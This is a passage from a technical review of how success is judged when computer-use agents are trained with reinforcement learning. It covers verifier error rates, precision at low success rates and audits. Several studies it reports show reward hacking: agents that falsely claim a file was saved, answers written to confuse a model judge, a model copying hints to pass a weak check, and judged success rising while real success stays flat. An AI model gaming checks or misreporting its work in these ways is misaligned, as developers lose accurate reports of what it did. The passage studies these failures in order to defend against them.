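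Knowledge alone was not always enough. Success on the Lean tasks rose only from 3.9% to 7.7% with the full collection of notes, though faulty tasks in that set limit how high any agent could score. An agent also can't learn from the notes what a particular user wants, because they describe what the software does for everyone.

The same material helped Kimi-K2.5, a weaker model that began with almost no successes in two of the programs. On the GRASS GIS tasks, it succeeded once in 102 attempts without help and 12 times with the full notes. On the Lean tasks, it had no successes in 78 attempts without help, three with the full notes, and six with the notes without pictures.

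That change could matter more to a developer than the scores suggest. If all the GRASS GIS tasks were equally hard, the notes would raise the share of Kimi's eight-attempt groups with at least one success from about 8% to about 63%. GRPO could then start learning from the agent's own successes. The agent would still have to keep the notes or learn to work without them, and Fu and colleagues did not test that step because they did no training.

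## How task success is judged, and how often the judgement is wrong

An agent succeeds when it does what the user asked, but training uses only the success signal, which is the verifier's judgement of whether the agent succeeded. The agent's first success is therefore useful for training only if the verifier accepts it and has not already accepted many failures, so the developer needs to know how often the verifier is wrong.

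### Four sources of a success signal

Developers can have task success judged by the agent itself, by a model that reads a recording of the attempt, by a judge that also inspects the machine, or by an executable check.

| Source | Evidence | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | What the agent writes at the end | The agent writes that it cancelled a booking, but the booking is still in the database |
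| A judge that reads screenshots | Recorded screens, often with the agent's actions | The right total appears in B14, but the agent never saved the file |
| A judge that inspects the environment | The recording and the live machine | Asked whether every slide has notes, the judge keeps scrolling and never reaches a verdict |
| An executable check | Files, databases or program state | The agent recognises Mount Hua in a photo and names the file "Mount Huashan.jpg", which is not on the list of accepted names |

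The agent's report takes no extra work to obtain, but it is the least trustworthy evidence. The booking example comes from *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes executable checks. When the recorded state and the agent's messages both bear on a requirement, *Veritas* judges it by the state.

A judge that reads screenshots is convenient for generated tasks because it needs no new code for each one. But the evidence that shows whether a task succeeded may never appear on the screen. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that screenshots can leave out the contents of a saved file and cannot confirm whether an edit has been saved.

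A judge that inspects the machine can open budget.xlsx and read B14. This takes longer, requires the machine to be as the agent left it, and can change what the judge is checking. For example, if the dialog about the Excel format is still open and the judge clicks the button to keep the format, the judge has finished the task itself. The slide example is also from *VeriCUA*, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It asked for a slide-by-slide comparison, although one slide without notes was enough to prove failure.

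An executable check normally gives the same verdict every time, but it recognises only the outcomes its author thought of. The Mount Hua task comes from OSWorld. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the agent had to add a column to a table in columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C.

Some developers combine these methods. *MemU-Bench* (2026), a test for GUI agents, uses code to compare fixed details such as timestamps with the app's database. It uses a model judge only to compare free text, such as the wording of a message.

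### Errors in executable checks

Checking scripts written by people seem to err mostly by rejecting successful attempts. Cui and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 OSWorld tasks and reviewed the scripts' verdicts by hand. They found no failures among the accepted attempts. Two reviewers agreed that 34 of the rejected attempts, about a fifth, had succeeded.

Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they audited recorded failures. The checker had rejected an acceptable result in eight of 57 OSWorld failures and five of 23 WebArena failures, but in none of the 24 from WorkArena, where the checks read database records. Because they audited only failures, they could not measure how often the checks accept bad results.

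Checks sometimes accept bad work. *Veritas* cites a review that found tests accepting wrong solutions in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that experts had already screened.

Generated tasks need generated checks, and models write these less reliably than people do. *Veritas* had one model, GLM-5.2, write checks without seeing a solution, then compared their verdicts with those of the official checks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the checks written with the paper's own harness scored 0.79 on customer-service conversations and 0.47 on command-line tasks. With seven other harnesses, scores on the same conversations ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, so agreement depended on the harness as well as the model. Like the human-written checks, the model's finished checks erred mainly by rejecting correct work. None of these tests involved using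 a GUI.

### Precision when successes are rare

Three measures describe a judge's errors:

- **Recall** is the share of real successes that the judge accepts.
- **False positive rate** is the share of failures that the judge accepts.
- **Precision** is the share of accepted attempts that are real successes.

Recall and the false positive rate describe the judge, but precision also depends on the agent. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, then

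precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The table shows what this judge would accept out of 1,000 attempts by agents of different ability.

| True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |
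| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% |

At a 1% success rate, 1,000 attempts include 990 failures and only ten successes. The judge wrongly accepts enough of the failures that they make up eleven of every twelve accepted attempts. If the agent never succeeds, any attempt the judge accepts is a failure, however accurate the judge is.

The judge's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct, is 90% in every row. Researchers often test judges on roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, and on such a test this judge's precision would also be about 90%. A developer whose agent succeeds once in 100 attempts would learn almost nothing from the accuracy figure, because a program that rejects every attempt would be 99% accurate for that agent.

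At a 1% success rate, a judge with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 90% precision. By the same calculation as for runs of failures, the judge would have to reject about 3,000 labelled failures in a row to put the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate at 0.1%.

Cui and colleagues showed the effect on real attempts. They used three kinds of judge, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess two agents' attempts at the same OSWorld tasks. The strong agent succeeded 55.9% of the time and the weak one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 22.4%, according to the official scripts. The table compares the judges' verdicts with human labels.

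| Evidence for the judge | Precision, strong → weak agent | Accuracy, strong → weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 85.7% → 68.4% | 73.8% → 79.8% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 87.1% → 76.6% | 83.7% → 86.7% |
| Recording and live machine | 94.0% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 93.4% |

With the weaker agent, every judge became more accurate and less precise. The weaker agent's failures were easier to recognise, which limited the fall in precision. The published figures imply that the inspecting judge accepted about 11% of the strong agent's failures but only 5% of the weak agent's. A developer therefore can't assume that a false positive rate measured on one agent applies to another. Even if the inspecting judge kept its 5% rate with an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts, its precision would be only about 15%.

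### OSReward: 1,019 attempts with human labels

The 90% judge in the example is about as good as the best one in the broadest test so far. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected new attempts instead of reusing a benchmark's verdicts, since those can be wrong too. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and other annotators removed the ambiguous and impossible ones, leaving about 800. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted these.

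Three people independently read every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning in each attempt. Their verdict stood if they all agreed; otherwise, two senior reviewers examined the attempt together and decided. The annotators counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or confirmed it on the machine. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures, and the labelling took about 800 hours.

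The researchers also picked out 284 hard attempts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. About 70% of the attempts are failures, and many of these failures look like completed tasks.

They then tested 27 model judges. Each judge read the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. The table shows six of them, along with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small open judge that they trained. The last two columns apply the precision formula to the rates measured on the full set.

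| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | False positive rate, hard attempts | Precision at 50% success | Precision at 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 89% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 32.3% | 88% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 54.5% | 83% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.5% | 20.8% | 57.9% | 82% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 82.8% | 76% | 3.1% |
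| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.5% | 65% | 1.8% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 14.0% | 42.4% | 86% | 5.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy of the 27, at 89.7%. The test does not include newer frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. The test's 579 failures are also too few to confirm a very low false positive rate, since a judge that caught all of them could still have a rate of about 0.5%.

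### Why judges pass failed attempts

Most of the judges are too lenient. Across all 27, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one, and the ratio is still about two to one for the strongest judges. The most common error for every judge is accepting an incomplete task, which accounts for two thirds of all errors. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5% of the hard failures.

One reason judges err is that they rely heavily on the agent's own account. *OSReward* found that 22.7% of verdicts changed when the agent's reasoning and actions were removed from the judge's input. Showing different screenshots changed only 5 to 7%, no more than the 6 to 9% that change when the same judge runs again on the same input. A failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore very likely to mislead a judge.

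Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so it isn't a simple fix. Removing only the reasoning lowered it by 1.8 points. Much of the useful information is in the actions, such as what the agent typed into a form that is no longer on the screen. Cui and colleagues found that the value of the text depends on the agent. When they added the agent's actions and written responses to the screenshots, the judge's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.7% for the strong agent but fell from 86.7% to 85.3% for the weak one. They attribute the fall to false statements in the weak agent's reasoning. An agent that starts with no successes is likely to make similar false statements.

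### Two further tests of judges

*VeriCUA* suggests that letting a judge inspect the machine does not by itself make its verdicts reliable. The paper compared judges' verdicts with executable checks on 614 attempts at desktop, phone and web tasks. Each judge could ask a separate model to look for missing evidence on the machine. With instructions alone, GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6 and a Qwen model with four billion parameters each agreed with the checks 68 to 70% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of task.

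The team then trained the small Qwen model to decide what to inspect and when to stop. Its agreement with the checks rose from 69.6% to 74.1%, and it used roughly half as much inspection text as GPT-5.4. It was trained only on desktop tasks but improved on all three kinds of task. Agreement was lowest on the web tasks, at 62.8% even for the trained judge. Some of the disagreement may be due to errors in the checks, which sometimes reject good work.

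These figures are much lower than the 93% accuracy of Cui and colleagues' inspecting judge, but the evaluations used different attempts, judge models and ground truth. Cui and colleagues' method agreed with the checks only 64% of the time when the *VeriCUA* team ran it with the four-billion-parameter model.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, obtained far fewer false positives on web tasks. Their Universal Verifier writes a list of requirements from the instruction alone, so it cannot fit them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and separately checks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. The table compares it with two earlier judges on two sets of human labels.

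| Judge | False positive rate, in-house labels | Recall, in-house labels | False positive rate, outside labels | Recall, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

The difference between a 1% and an 8% false positive rate matters a great deal when successes are rare. If 1% of attempts succeed, the Universal Verifier's precision would be about 41% with the in-house figures and 8% with the outside ones. Its designer also used the in-house set while improving the verifier. The published rates imply that only about 60 of that set's 140 attempts are failures, so the 1% figure reflects at most one error.

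Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge lowered its false positive rate on the in-house set from 45% to 10%. Its recall also fell, from 76% to 56%, meaning it missed more of the actual successes.

Human annotators are lenient too. After the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Before reading it, they had agreed with one another about as often as the verifier agreed with them. This is a reason to prefer labels like OSReward's, where several people read each attempt and senior reviewers settle disagreements.

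### Voting

The simplest fix for an unreliable judge is to ask it several times. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su et al., 2025) queries an open Qwen model four times about each attempt and accepts the attempt only if all four answers are positive. The judge gets every screenshot but none of the agent's text. The researchers labelled a sample of a small agent's attempts by hand to measure the effect of each of these choices.

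| Evidence and rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only | 47.5% | 40.4% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% |
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% |
| All screenshots, with four positive answers required | 61.5% | 51.1% |

If the four answers were independent, a judge with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would accept a failure all four times only once in 10,000 failed attempts. Requiring all four answers to agree that an attempt succeeded would lower recall to 66%, but at a 1% success rate it would raise precision from 8% to 98%.

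Based on the figures in the table, voting removed only about 40% of the wrong acceptances, along with 17% of the correct ones. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, and using different models helps little more because they are often wrong about the same attempts. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of three top judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. Adding votes also cannot reveal an unsaved file if every judge sees the same screenshots.

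Voting also costs more. *OSReward* estimates that a modest training run needs 51,200 judgements, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Requiring four answers for each judgement would roughly quadruple those costs.

### Reference elements from a successful attempt

A judge may do better if it can see what the finished task should look like. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a reference for phone tasks. GPT-4o attempts each generated task, and a filter keeps the attempts that appear to have succeeded. A model then marks the elements that matter in the last screenshot of each remaining attempt, such as the name and time of a new calendar event. During training, the judge compares the agent's current screen with the marked screenshot and reads the agent's earlier actions.

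Judges with these references reached over 90% accuracy on more than 300 attempts from AndroidWorld. The researchers report accuracy and a score that combines precision with recall, but not the false positive rate, which a developer would need to predict how the method would work with a very weak agent.

The reference comes from an earlier attempt, so if the filter lets a failed attempt through, the judge will compare every later attempt with a wrong answer. The judge may also misjudge a correct result that looks different from the reference. And if success depends on something that isn't on the screen, such as a saved file, marking the elements does not make it visible.

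### Separating the task writer from the reward writer

For generated tasks, a developer can use executable checks instead of judges, but a model has to write the checks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *CUA-GYM* that a single model should not write both the solution and the check, because the check then tends to test whether the agent followed the same procedure as the model's solution. In the budget task, such a check might look for the exact formula that the model inserted and reject a different formula that gives the same total.

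Their pipeline divides the work between two coding agents:

1. One agent writes a script for the starting state and another for the finished state, then runs them on two virtual machines.
2. The other agent receives the instruction and the two machines, but not the scripts. It breaks the task into requirements and writes a reward function that returns a score between 0 and 1.
3. A coordinating agent sends both back to work until the reward function can tell the two machines apart.
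4. Models vote on whether the task is clear, possible and hard to cheat.
5. A stronger teacher model attempts the task, to confirm that an agent can solve it and that the reward follows real success.

The team produced 32,112 tasks this way for 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications. Each task required two virtual machines and several rounds of coding, plus the teacher's attempts.

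The separation is incomplete because the reward writer can see the finished state. If the first agent misunderstood the instruction, its mistake may carry over into the check. Wang and colleagues also note that the rewards depend only on the final state. An agent that deletes a document and recreates it gets the same reward as one that edits it cleanly. Some checks may also be too loose, or measure something that usually accompanies success rather than success itself.

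### Repairs that need a known success

Some of these repairs are unavailable when nobody has yet completed the task. GSAR needs a successful end state for each task, and for some tasks that GPT-4o could not do, people provided one by completing the task by hand. A developer who can do that could also record the demonstration and train the agent on it directly.

CUA-Gym avoids this problem at first because a script builds the finished state without anyone operating the program, so a reward function can exist before the first successful attempt. But the final filter keeps only tasks that the teacher can solve. WildAWM's solvability gate does the same with its pool of agents. Without the teacher, the developer would have to assume that a state built by a script can also be reached with a mouse and keyboard.

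Voting, inspecting the machine and writing requirements in advance all work without a successful attempt at the target task. So does testing that a check rejects the untouched machine, as WildAWM and *Veritas* do. However, a check that rejects everything would pass this test, so the test doesn't measure recall.

An agent that starts with no successes produces plenty of failures, which are all the developer needs to measure the judge's false positive rate. Measuring recall requires real successes. The developer can run the judge on the agent's attempts and have a person read the ones it accepts. For the 90% judge and an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts, the person would read 108 attempts out of 1,000 and find nine of the ten real successes. This would take about 85 hours at the rate of OSReward's labelling, which was roughly 47 minutes per attempt.

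## What wrong success signals teach an agent

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in testing. Wrongly accepting a failure only inflates the score in a test, but in training it makes the agent more likely to fail in the same way again. If the agent sometimes succeeds, rewards for its real successes help counteract this, but an agent that always fails is rewarded only for failures.

### Expected reward when the judge makes mistakes

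Let p be the agent's true success rate on a task. Its average reward is then

expected reward = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

With a judge that has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, an agent with success rate p receives an average reward of 0.1 + 0.8p. If its success rate rises by ten percentage points, its average reward rises by only eight, so the learning signal is weaker than with a perfect judge. But the agent still gets more reward by succeeding more often, as long as the judge accepts successes more often than failures and both acceptance rates stay the same throughout training.

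When p is zero, the first term disappears and the expected reward equals the false positive rate. The judge's recall no longer matters, because there are no successes to recognise. A perfect judge would give eight failures the same reward, and the agent would learn nothing from them. The 90% judge wrongly accepts at least one attempt in about 57% of such groups. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. Every difference in reward within the group comes from the judge's error, so training can reinforce only the behaviour in attempts that the judge wrongly accepted.

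How much harm this does depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If the judge errs at random, it is equally likely to accept any of the eight failures. Over many groups, the pushes cancel out on average, so the developer wastes computing time and the agent drifts a little. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which reinforcement learning tolerated random errors in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss. But random rewards are not always neutral, and Zhang also mentions work in which they greatly raised a model's mathematics score through a side effect of the way GRPO limits each update.

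### Errors that the agent can learn to cause

Most judges' errors depend on what the agent does. Suppose that in the budget task the agent never manages to save the file. In 20% of its attempts, it ends by writing that it has saved it. The judge accepts 30% of the attempts with this claim and 5% of those without it, so its overall false positive rate is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

This judge has the same false positive rate as the one that errs by chance, but the agent can raise its reward by making the claim more often. If training leads the agent to make the claim every time, the judged success rate will triple to 30%, while true success stays at zero. The false positive rate that the developer measured before training will also be out of date, even though the judge hasn't changed. The numbers are invented, but the weakness is realistic, since OSReward's judges relied heavily on the agent's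 own account.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated robot arm that had to assemble a part with a nut. A general vision-language model watched the robot and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Over five training runs, the judged reward rose, but the robot never completed the assembly. The judge missed some real successes and often declared success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. A robot trained this way earns little extra reward for going further. The experiment did not involve operating software, but it is the clearest example of judged success rising while true success stays at zero.

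Gumbsch and colleagues improved the judge by rewriting its instructions before training. They cut between three and ten expert demonstrations into clips that end at different points, so that even a successful demonstration supplies many examples of unfinished work. A second model then proposes new wordings for the instructions, and the system keeps a wording if it does better on

score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

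The small weight on successes makes avoiding false positives the priority, but it also lets instructions to reject everything score 1.00, when a perfect judge would score 1.01. The search rarely recovers once it finds such instructions, so the researchers run it several times from different starting points. The improved judges led to better robot performance across a range of simulated tasks. But the method needs expert demonstrations, which a developer may lack when no agent can do the task.

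### SeekJudge: two verdicts on every attempt

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far judged and checked success diverge when GUI agents train on a judge's verdicts. They used GRPO to train separate Qwen3-VL-8B agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the slide program Impress and the operating system. They repeated the training with rewards from OSWorld's executable checks and from each of three model judges. In every run, they also scored each training attempt with OSWorld's checks, even when the reward came from a judge.

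CUAJudge, one of the three judges, comes from ACuRL, the system that fits new tasks to the agent's recent results. It reads many screenshots together and answers yes or no. OS-Themis also answers yes or no, but divides the work among several model roles. SeekJudge, the researchers' own judge, first turns the attempt into a written timeline, with one role describing what changed at each step and another identifying the control each click hit. A third role reads the timeline and chooses screenshots to ask about, and a fourth answers each question from a single screenshot.

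The decision to look at one screenshot at a time came from a test of CUAJudge on 123 attempts. For each attempt, the researchers always included one screenshot that was enough to show whether the attempt had succeeded. Adding other screenshots from the same attempt made the judge more lenient, lowering precision from 56% to 45% and raising recall slightly.

The table shows results over 75 training updates, averaged over the three kinds of task. The "gap" is the judged pass rate minus the pass rate according to OSWorld's checks. The last column gives success on separate test tasks, averaged over five evaluations during training.

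| Source of reward | Rise in judged pass rate | Rise in checked pass rate | Gap, start → end | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checks | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0 → 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | +8.2 → +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | −7.4 → +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | −16.9 → −13.9 | 25.6% |

A developer who watched only the judged pass rate would have chosen CUAJudge, which produced the fastest apparent progress. The checks confirmed only about a sixth of that progress, compared with about two thirds for SeekJudge.

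CUAJudge was also stricter than the checks at the start of training, with a pass rate 7.4 points lower, so testing it on the untrained agent would have shown no sign of leniency. By the end, its pass rate was 17.7 points higher than that of the checks, because the agent was producing more attempts that the judge accepted and the checks rejected.

Some of those attempts may have been correct, since OSWorld's checks are also imperfect. Wan and colleagues compared the checks with a judge built on GPT-5.5 on about 1,000 separate attempts and found 71 disagreements. A person who reviewed these without knowing which verdict came from the judge agreed with the judge on 48. This result cannot show how much of the 25-point rise in the gap was real success, because it involved a different judge from CUAJudge and attempts from outside these training runs. The low test score suggests that much of the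 rise was not real success, although that score also came from the checks.

SeekJudge's lead over the checks in the last column is within the noise. Wan and colleagues also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and SeekJudge's lead averaged 3.3 points across the two agents, with a standard error of about 1.2. Agents that learned from SeekJudge's verdicts did slightly better on new tasks than agents that learned from the checks, but the checks gave the highest success rates on the training tasks.

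SeekJudge probably gets good results partly because its reward is graded, adding a score for the whole attempt to twice the average score of its steps. UI-TARS reached 38.8% test success on Impress with this reward, compared with 35.9% with yes-or-no rewards from SeekJudge. For an agent that always fails, grading would also create differences among eight failed attempts. That could help if the higher scores reflected real progress, but would do harm if they reflected the judge's mistakes.

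All of these agents began with some successes, which the standard version of SeekJudge needs. It turns its ratings into a reward using a small statistical model fitted to about 1,000 attempts by untrained agents, labelled by OSWorld's checks. If every attempt had failed, the model would have had no successes to fit. A version fitted to other labelled attempts reached 36.5% on Impress with UI-TARS, still above the 30.4% reached with OSWorld's checks.

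### Repairing a verifier after an agent exploits it

Developers sometimes discover a weakness in a verifier only when an agent exploits it during training. The *Gaia2* benchmark (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone, though agents call the apps directly instead of using the screen. When the researchers used an early version of its verifier as the reward, an agent learned to write answers that confused the verifier's model judge into accepting them. This happened on search tasks, where the final answer is the only action the verifier can check. Adding a general check on the answer's style stopped the exploit in later runs.

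The benchmark's verifier has 99% precision and 95% recall on 450 human-labelled attempts. These figures help in choosing a verifier, but a fixed set of attempts can't include everything an agent might learn to do during training.

### Does training amplify a verifier's errors?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a model increasingly exploit a verifier's mistakes or the model just keeps making the errors it made before. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes both accounts. The studies on each side use text, arithmetic or code rather than GUI tasks.

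The case for inheritance starts from a mathematical result. Suppose training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Optimal training then raises the probability of every accepted answer to a task by the same factor, so accepted answers become more common but the proportion of them that are wrong stays the same.

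Inheritance would still be a serious problem for an agent that rarely succeeds. If it succeeds in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of the attempts that the 90% judge accepts are real successes. Training could then raise the judged success rate towards 100% while the true rate rose to about 8%. That improves on 1%, but nearly all attempts would be failures that earn the full reward. If the agent started with no successes, its true success rate would stay at zero.

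Zhang's experiment provides the most careful evidence for inheritance. He trained a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short tasks, basing the reward on either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about 105 per task. He fixed the main predictions and the analysis in advance and ran each version five times, for 400 updates per run.

The small set of tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the small set, with an upper limit of 0.75 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the small set and failed the large one. About 48% were wrong, and the rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger set. Wrong programs were as common in the first few updates as later, and the untrained model had already made the same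 kinds of error. Training had apparently given the model no new way to exploit the tests. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models and short training runs.

Li and colleagues report that, in work by Khalifa and colleagues, reinforcement learning amplified a form of cheating that the model had picked up from a small amount of contaminated training data. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could slow learning, stall it or make it collapse. According to Zhang, the pattern of errors in that study mattered more than their number. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a study by Helff and colleagues in which models had to find a general rule from labelled examples. The models instead learned to list each example's label, which the verifier accepted because it checked only the labels.

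Li and colleagues suggest that both accounts can be right, depending on how many tasks share the same mistake. They trained a tiny model to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. The effect was much stronger with GRPO and groups of eight, where the share fell by about 10 points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 points with a shared one.

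The number of problems that share a mistake matters because one set of weights handles all the problems. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, while rejecting it and rewarding another answer makes it less likely on all of them. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared a mistake no longer mattered.

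This suggests that mistakes by executable checks and model judges affect training differently. A check's accepting the wrong file name in one task resembles the mistakes that training removed, whereas a judge that accepts a confident claim of success will probably do so in every task, which resembles the kind of mistake that training amplified. Li and colleagues did not test checks or judges on GUI agents, and they offer their explanation of the earlier studies only as a hypothesis.

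An agent with no successes also loses the protection that the other tasks gave in this experiment. Those tasks made the wrong answer less likely only because they rewarded a different one. If the agent fails every attempt at a task and a strict verifier rejects them all, every reward is zero and the task has no effect on the model. Strictly checked tasks could therefore counteract a lenient judge only if the agent sometimes solved them.

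The effect of wrong success signals also depends on what share of accepted answers are wrong before training. Moya and colleagues varied this share in a simple simulated choice problem. At 10%, the model became more accurate as its reward rose. At 30%, its accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. For an agent with no successes, the share is 100%, because every accepted answer is wrong.

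### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that the training data alone are not enough to reveal the problem, even with a complete record of every task, response, verdict, probability and gradient. The proof assumes that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response, so its only errors are false positives. It also assumes that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

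The argument compares two possible worlds in which the verifier accepts exactly the same responses. In the first, all of those responses are correct, while in the second, some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so it runs the same way in both. The two records are statistically identical, and no program can determine from them which world they came from.

By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that some accepted responses are wrong cannot be sure from the record which ones they are. An automatic adjustment that uses only the record also cannot guarantee fewer wrong responses without losing correct ones, because the verdicts could have been the same if the responses it suppresses were the correct ones.

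In the budget task, the record might contain 50 accepted attempts that all end with the right total on the screen. If the judge never opens the file, its verdicts would be the same whether or not the agent had saved it. A person who opens the files can tell the difference, but is using information that the record did not contain, as is someone who reads the responses and knows what a right answer looks like. The proof therefore allows for finding errors by inspection, but rules out relying on rising rewards, stable gradients or more verdicts from the same judge to find them.

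Moya and colleagues illustrated the danger by training a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. In the initial training data, 30% of the answers were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% would fail the verifier's check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

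### What an independent audit adds

An audit breaks the tie between the two worlds because it finds out, without using the judge, whether an accepted attempt really succeeded. Suppose a share q of the accepted attempts are failures. If the developer audits n of them at random, the chance of finding only real successes is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of finding a failure, the developer needs

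n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − q)

The table gives the number of audits, with the time they would take at OSReward's rate of about 47 minutes per attempt.

| Share of accepted attempts that are failures | Audits needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 2 | 1.6 hours |
| 50% | 5 | 4 hours |
| 20% | 14 | 11 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 23 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 46 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 234 hours |

The 92% in the first row is the share for the 90% judge and an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts. Two audits would almost certainly expose the problem, and one is enough if the agent never succeeds. The weakest agents therefore need the fewest audits, and they are also the agents whose training can suffer most from a lenient judge.

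The developer has to audit new attempts throughout training, because CUAJudge was stricter than OSWorld's checks before training and much more lenient afterwards. The audited attempts must be chosen at random, and the auditor needs evidence that the judge didn't have, since a person who looks at the same screenshots may also miss an unsaved file. Auditing some rejected attempts would show how often the judge rejects successful ones.

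Wan and colleagues' second verdict on every attempt served as an automatic audit. A developer who uses a model judge for most tasks could do the same by including some tasks that also have executable checks. If judged success on those tasks rose faster than checked success, the developer would need to stop and investigate. This audit would catch only cheating that also works on the checked tasks.

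Audits can also guide training. Moya and colleagues calculate the change to the model that would make the audited errors less likely, then remove the part that would alter how fast the acceptance rate grows. Because the verifier in their theory accepts every correct answer, any probability taken from wrong accepted answers must then go to correct ones. In the digit task, ordinary GRPO had ended with 2.2% of answers correct. With this correction, the same starting model ended at 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and at 95.2% when they audited about a quarter. But the model already gave many correct answers at the start. If an agent has no successes, audits can stop training from rewarding its failures but can't produce successes.

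### Completing the task is not the same as behaving safely

Even a judge that is always right about whether the task was completed can miss something else the user cares about. For example, an agent might type a password into a fake login page and then save budget.xlsx correctly. A check that reads only cell B14 would give it full reward.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether GUI agents become safer as they become more capable. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on successful trajectories and measured it on OSWorld and on OS-BLIND, a test in which harmless instructions lead to harm because of the context. Their system, SCOPE, adds two kinds of safety demonstration to the successful trajectories. In 460 demonstrations, the agent notices a hazard such as a deceptive pop-up or a fake website, avoids it and finishes the task. In the other 81, it refuses because the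 request is harmful or cannot be completed safely.

| Training | OSWorld success | Attacks avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Successful trajectories only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| With hazard avoidance | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| With refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| With both | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| With both, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

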